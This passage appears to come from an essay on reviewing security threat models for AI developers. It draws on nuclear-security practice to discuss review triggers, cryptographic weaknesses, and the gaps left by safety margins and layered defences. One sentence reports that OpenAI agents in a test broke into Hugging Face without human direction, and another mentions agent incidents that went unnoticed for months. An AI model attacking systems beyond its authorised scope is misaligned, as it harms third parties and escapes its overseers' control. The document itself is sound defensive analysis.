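The IAEA suggests reviewing a design basis threat every 12 to 18 months. It says a review should happen earlier if an event significantly changes the threat, even if the event is in another country or has nothing to do with nuclear material. The same applies if there is a change in the law, in who is responsible for security, or at a facility in a way that could make an attack more harmful. An operator, a government agency or a technical organisation can also ask for a review.

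Reviewing a threat often doesn't lead to revising it. The NRC has reviewed threats since 1979, and by 2006 it was doing so twice a year. GAO found that the NRC had revised its design basis threat for power plants only twice by then, both times after an attack. After the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center and an intrusion at a nuclear plant that year, it added vehicle bombs. It made the second revision in 2003, after September 11. The commissioners then said they expected a period of "regulatory stability" so that plants could catch up. That was reasonable because guards and fences take time to change, but attackers don't have to wait for them.

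For AI, even the IAEA's interval is probably too long. If a new ability appears at a random point in an 18-month cycle, the next review starts nine months later on average. If open-weight models still trail the best ones by about three months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, criminals could use the ability in a model of their own for about six months before the review began. The cost also falls quickly. At the rate RAND reported, with the computing needed for a given performance halving every eight months, it would shrink by a factor of

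2^(18/8) ≈ 4.8

over the 18 months. An attack that was too expensive for a small group at one review might be affordable at the next.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has helped weaker attackers, though unevenly. In *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), Amazon's security team described a financially motivated attacker with limited technical skill who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. The attacker mostly relied on basic lapses by the firewalls' owners, and moved on when a target was well defended. AI seems to have helped the attacker reach many more victims without making them much better at breaking into well-defended targets.

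That was early in the year, and the models have improved since. The study of novices that Zhang describes found a large improvement on biosecurity questions, but answering questions is easier than carrying out an attack. In July, OpenAI's agents did carry out an attack, breaking into Hugging Face without any person directing them. But they were part of a test with tens of thousands of agents, which few amateurs could afford to run.

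These cases make RAND's classes harder to use. If one criminal with AI agents can do the work of the ten professionals in an OC3 operation, the attack has the staff and perhaps the budget of OC1 or OC2 but the abilities of OC3. A company that classifies attackers by counting people will rank this attacker too low. It would be better to describe what an attacker can do and how many targets they can attack at once, and to test regularly how much of that one person can achieve with the best available model.

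### When attackers might be able to break encryption

Many threat models, including Fett's, assume that attackers can't break encryption without the keys. RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft also depend on encryption.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

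NIST's newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to move their systems to those standards several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems sooner. On December 2, the US government had called for a faster move, which eight large technology companies supported in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

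The assumption about encryption was wrong from the day designers wrote it down, because the weaknesses had always existed. According to Herley's argument, a successful attack eventually exposes this kind of mistake. Here researchers found it before any publicly known attack, which is a much less harmful way to learn of it. Anthropic and OpenAI give this as a reason for testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release.

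Cryptographers use a simple rule, usually credited to the mathematician Michele Mosca, to decide how urgent such a change is. Let x be how long the data must stay secret, y the time needed to replace the old encryption, and z the time until attackers can break it. The owner has a problem if

x + y > z.

An eavesdropper can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once the encryption can be broken. If the data is still valuable then, the attacker loses nothing by waiting.

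Suppose a company sends weights between two sites, the weights stay valuable for one year after they are sent, and the company plans to take four years to replace its encryption. It is safe only if attackers need more than five years to exploit the weakness in the current encryption. If it replaces the encryption in six months, it is safe as long as they need more than a year and a half. The company can't control how long attackers will need and may not be able to estimate it, but it can replace its encryption sooner. It can also, in a sense, shorten the time its data stays valuable, by not sending anything over those links that will still matter in a few years.

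A fixed review date would have handled this badly. A company that reviews its threat model every 18 months and finished a review in November 2026 would not start another until May 2028, almost a year after Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their encryption. The IAEA's triggers work better because they include events outside the nuclear industry. The agency also tells governments to be ready to act even when they only suspect that attackers have an unexpected capability. AI developers should also review their threat model whenever a model does something in a test that they had assumed attackers couldn't do.

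When a threat changes, someone still has to tell the defenders. The two companies say they told the government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Keeping the details secret was probably right, since publishing them could have helped attackers, but it meant that most defenders could not update their threat models and kept relying on the old assumption. The IAEA recommends a standing arrangement for sharing threat information with operators when there isn't time for a full reassessment. AI companies and their suppliers need a similar arrangement.

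### What each remedy leaves uncovered

Designers have several ways to protect themselves against a mistaken specification, and each one works for some mistakes better than others.

| Remedy | Helps when | Doesn't help when |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | The attacker is somewhat stronger than expected | The attacker is far stronger or uses another route |
| Independent layers | One safeguard fails | Every layer depends on the same false assumption |
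| Preset higher alert levels | A known threat suddenly rises for a while | The change is permanent or the attack is of a new kind |
| Trigger-based review | Someone notices that the threat has changed | The attacks are hidden, or the mistake was there from the start |
| Outside review | Cost or habit has influenced the specification | The reviewers share the assumption or can't see the evidence |

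A margin is useful only if it is about the right size. At Fukushima, the water was about two and a half times as high as the estimated 5.7 metres, so even doubling the estimate would not have been enough. Engineers who add 20 or 50 per cent are usually allowing for errors in a calculation, but TEPCO's calculation started from the wrong earthquake. Similarly, a thicker vault door would not have helped against distillation.

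How a safeguard performs just past its margin also matters. In its 2007 rule, the NRC says it expects guards who face an attacker beyond their limits to keep responding with a "graded reduction in effectiveness". Some systems fail gradually, but the storeroom in the earlier example went from 0.72 to zero when the attacker got one better tool. A designer can find such sudden drops by testing against attackers slightly stronger than the specified one. GAO reported in 2006 that the NRC had approved such exercises, but they were voluntary and open only to plants that had clearly defeated the first two mock attacks. They would therefore have provided the least information about the plants most likely to fail.

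Layers help only as far as they are really independent. Suppose a company protects its weights with four layers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose all four use the same encryption algorithm, and there is a 1 per cent chance that attackers can break it. The total is then roughly

0.01 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.01,

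which is about 100 times higher. Adding a fifth layer with the same algorithm would make almost no difference. Using a different algorithm for one layer would help, and so would a guard who checks what people carry out of the building.

The IAEA recommends deciding in advance on a series of higher threat levels, with extra measures for each. An AI company might plan to suspend remote access at the first level and disconnect its most valuable models at the next. Planning ahead saves time in an emergency, when people would otherwise argue about what to do. But such measures are hard to keep up for long, as the Energy Department learned when months of overtime exhausted its guards. If the threat has changed permanently, the company needs a new specification. It should decide when each alert will end, or when permanent measures will replace the temporary ones.

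Triggers depend on someone noticing the event. OpenAI took months to discover two of its most serious agent incidents, so a trigger based on them would have fired months late. As a backup, a company could give each exclusion in its threat model an expiry date, after which someone has to justify it again. "Attackers can't break our encryption" might have come up for review every six months, with a named person responsible for asking cryptographers whether they still believed it.

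Outside reviewers are most useful when insiders have a reason to prefer a particular answer. GAO improved the NRC's process because it could compare the staff's original recommendations with the final version. It also attended mock attacks, which the NRC had begun holding at each plant every three years instead of every eight, and found that guards at one might have learned the scenario beforehand. Plant operators will soon run these exercises themselves. The American Nuclear Society reports that an NRC official said the agency was not giving up all control, but someone independent will need to be able to detect a leak like that.

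But reviewers can share a mistake with the people they review. Most of the academics who reviewed papers on tiny pixel changes worked on the same problem and accepted its definition. When GAO asked intelligence and law enforcement officials about the NRC's assumed number of attackers, the officials had no information that contradicted it but stressed that such numbers were very uncertain. An independent reviewer can't correct a figure when nobody has better evidence. It helps to include people from another field, who are more likely to ask why an attacker would alter a sign's pixels instead of knocking the sign over.

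TEPCO's 2008 calculation shows that finding the mistake may not be enough. A company can decide in advance what it must do, and by when, if a new estimate of the threat is worse than the old one. For example, it might commit to moving its model weights offline within a week if a test shows that attackers could break their encryption, and to keeping them offline until it has replaced that encryption.
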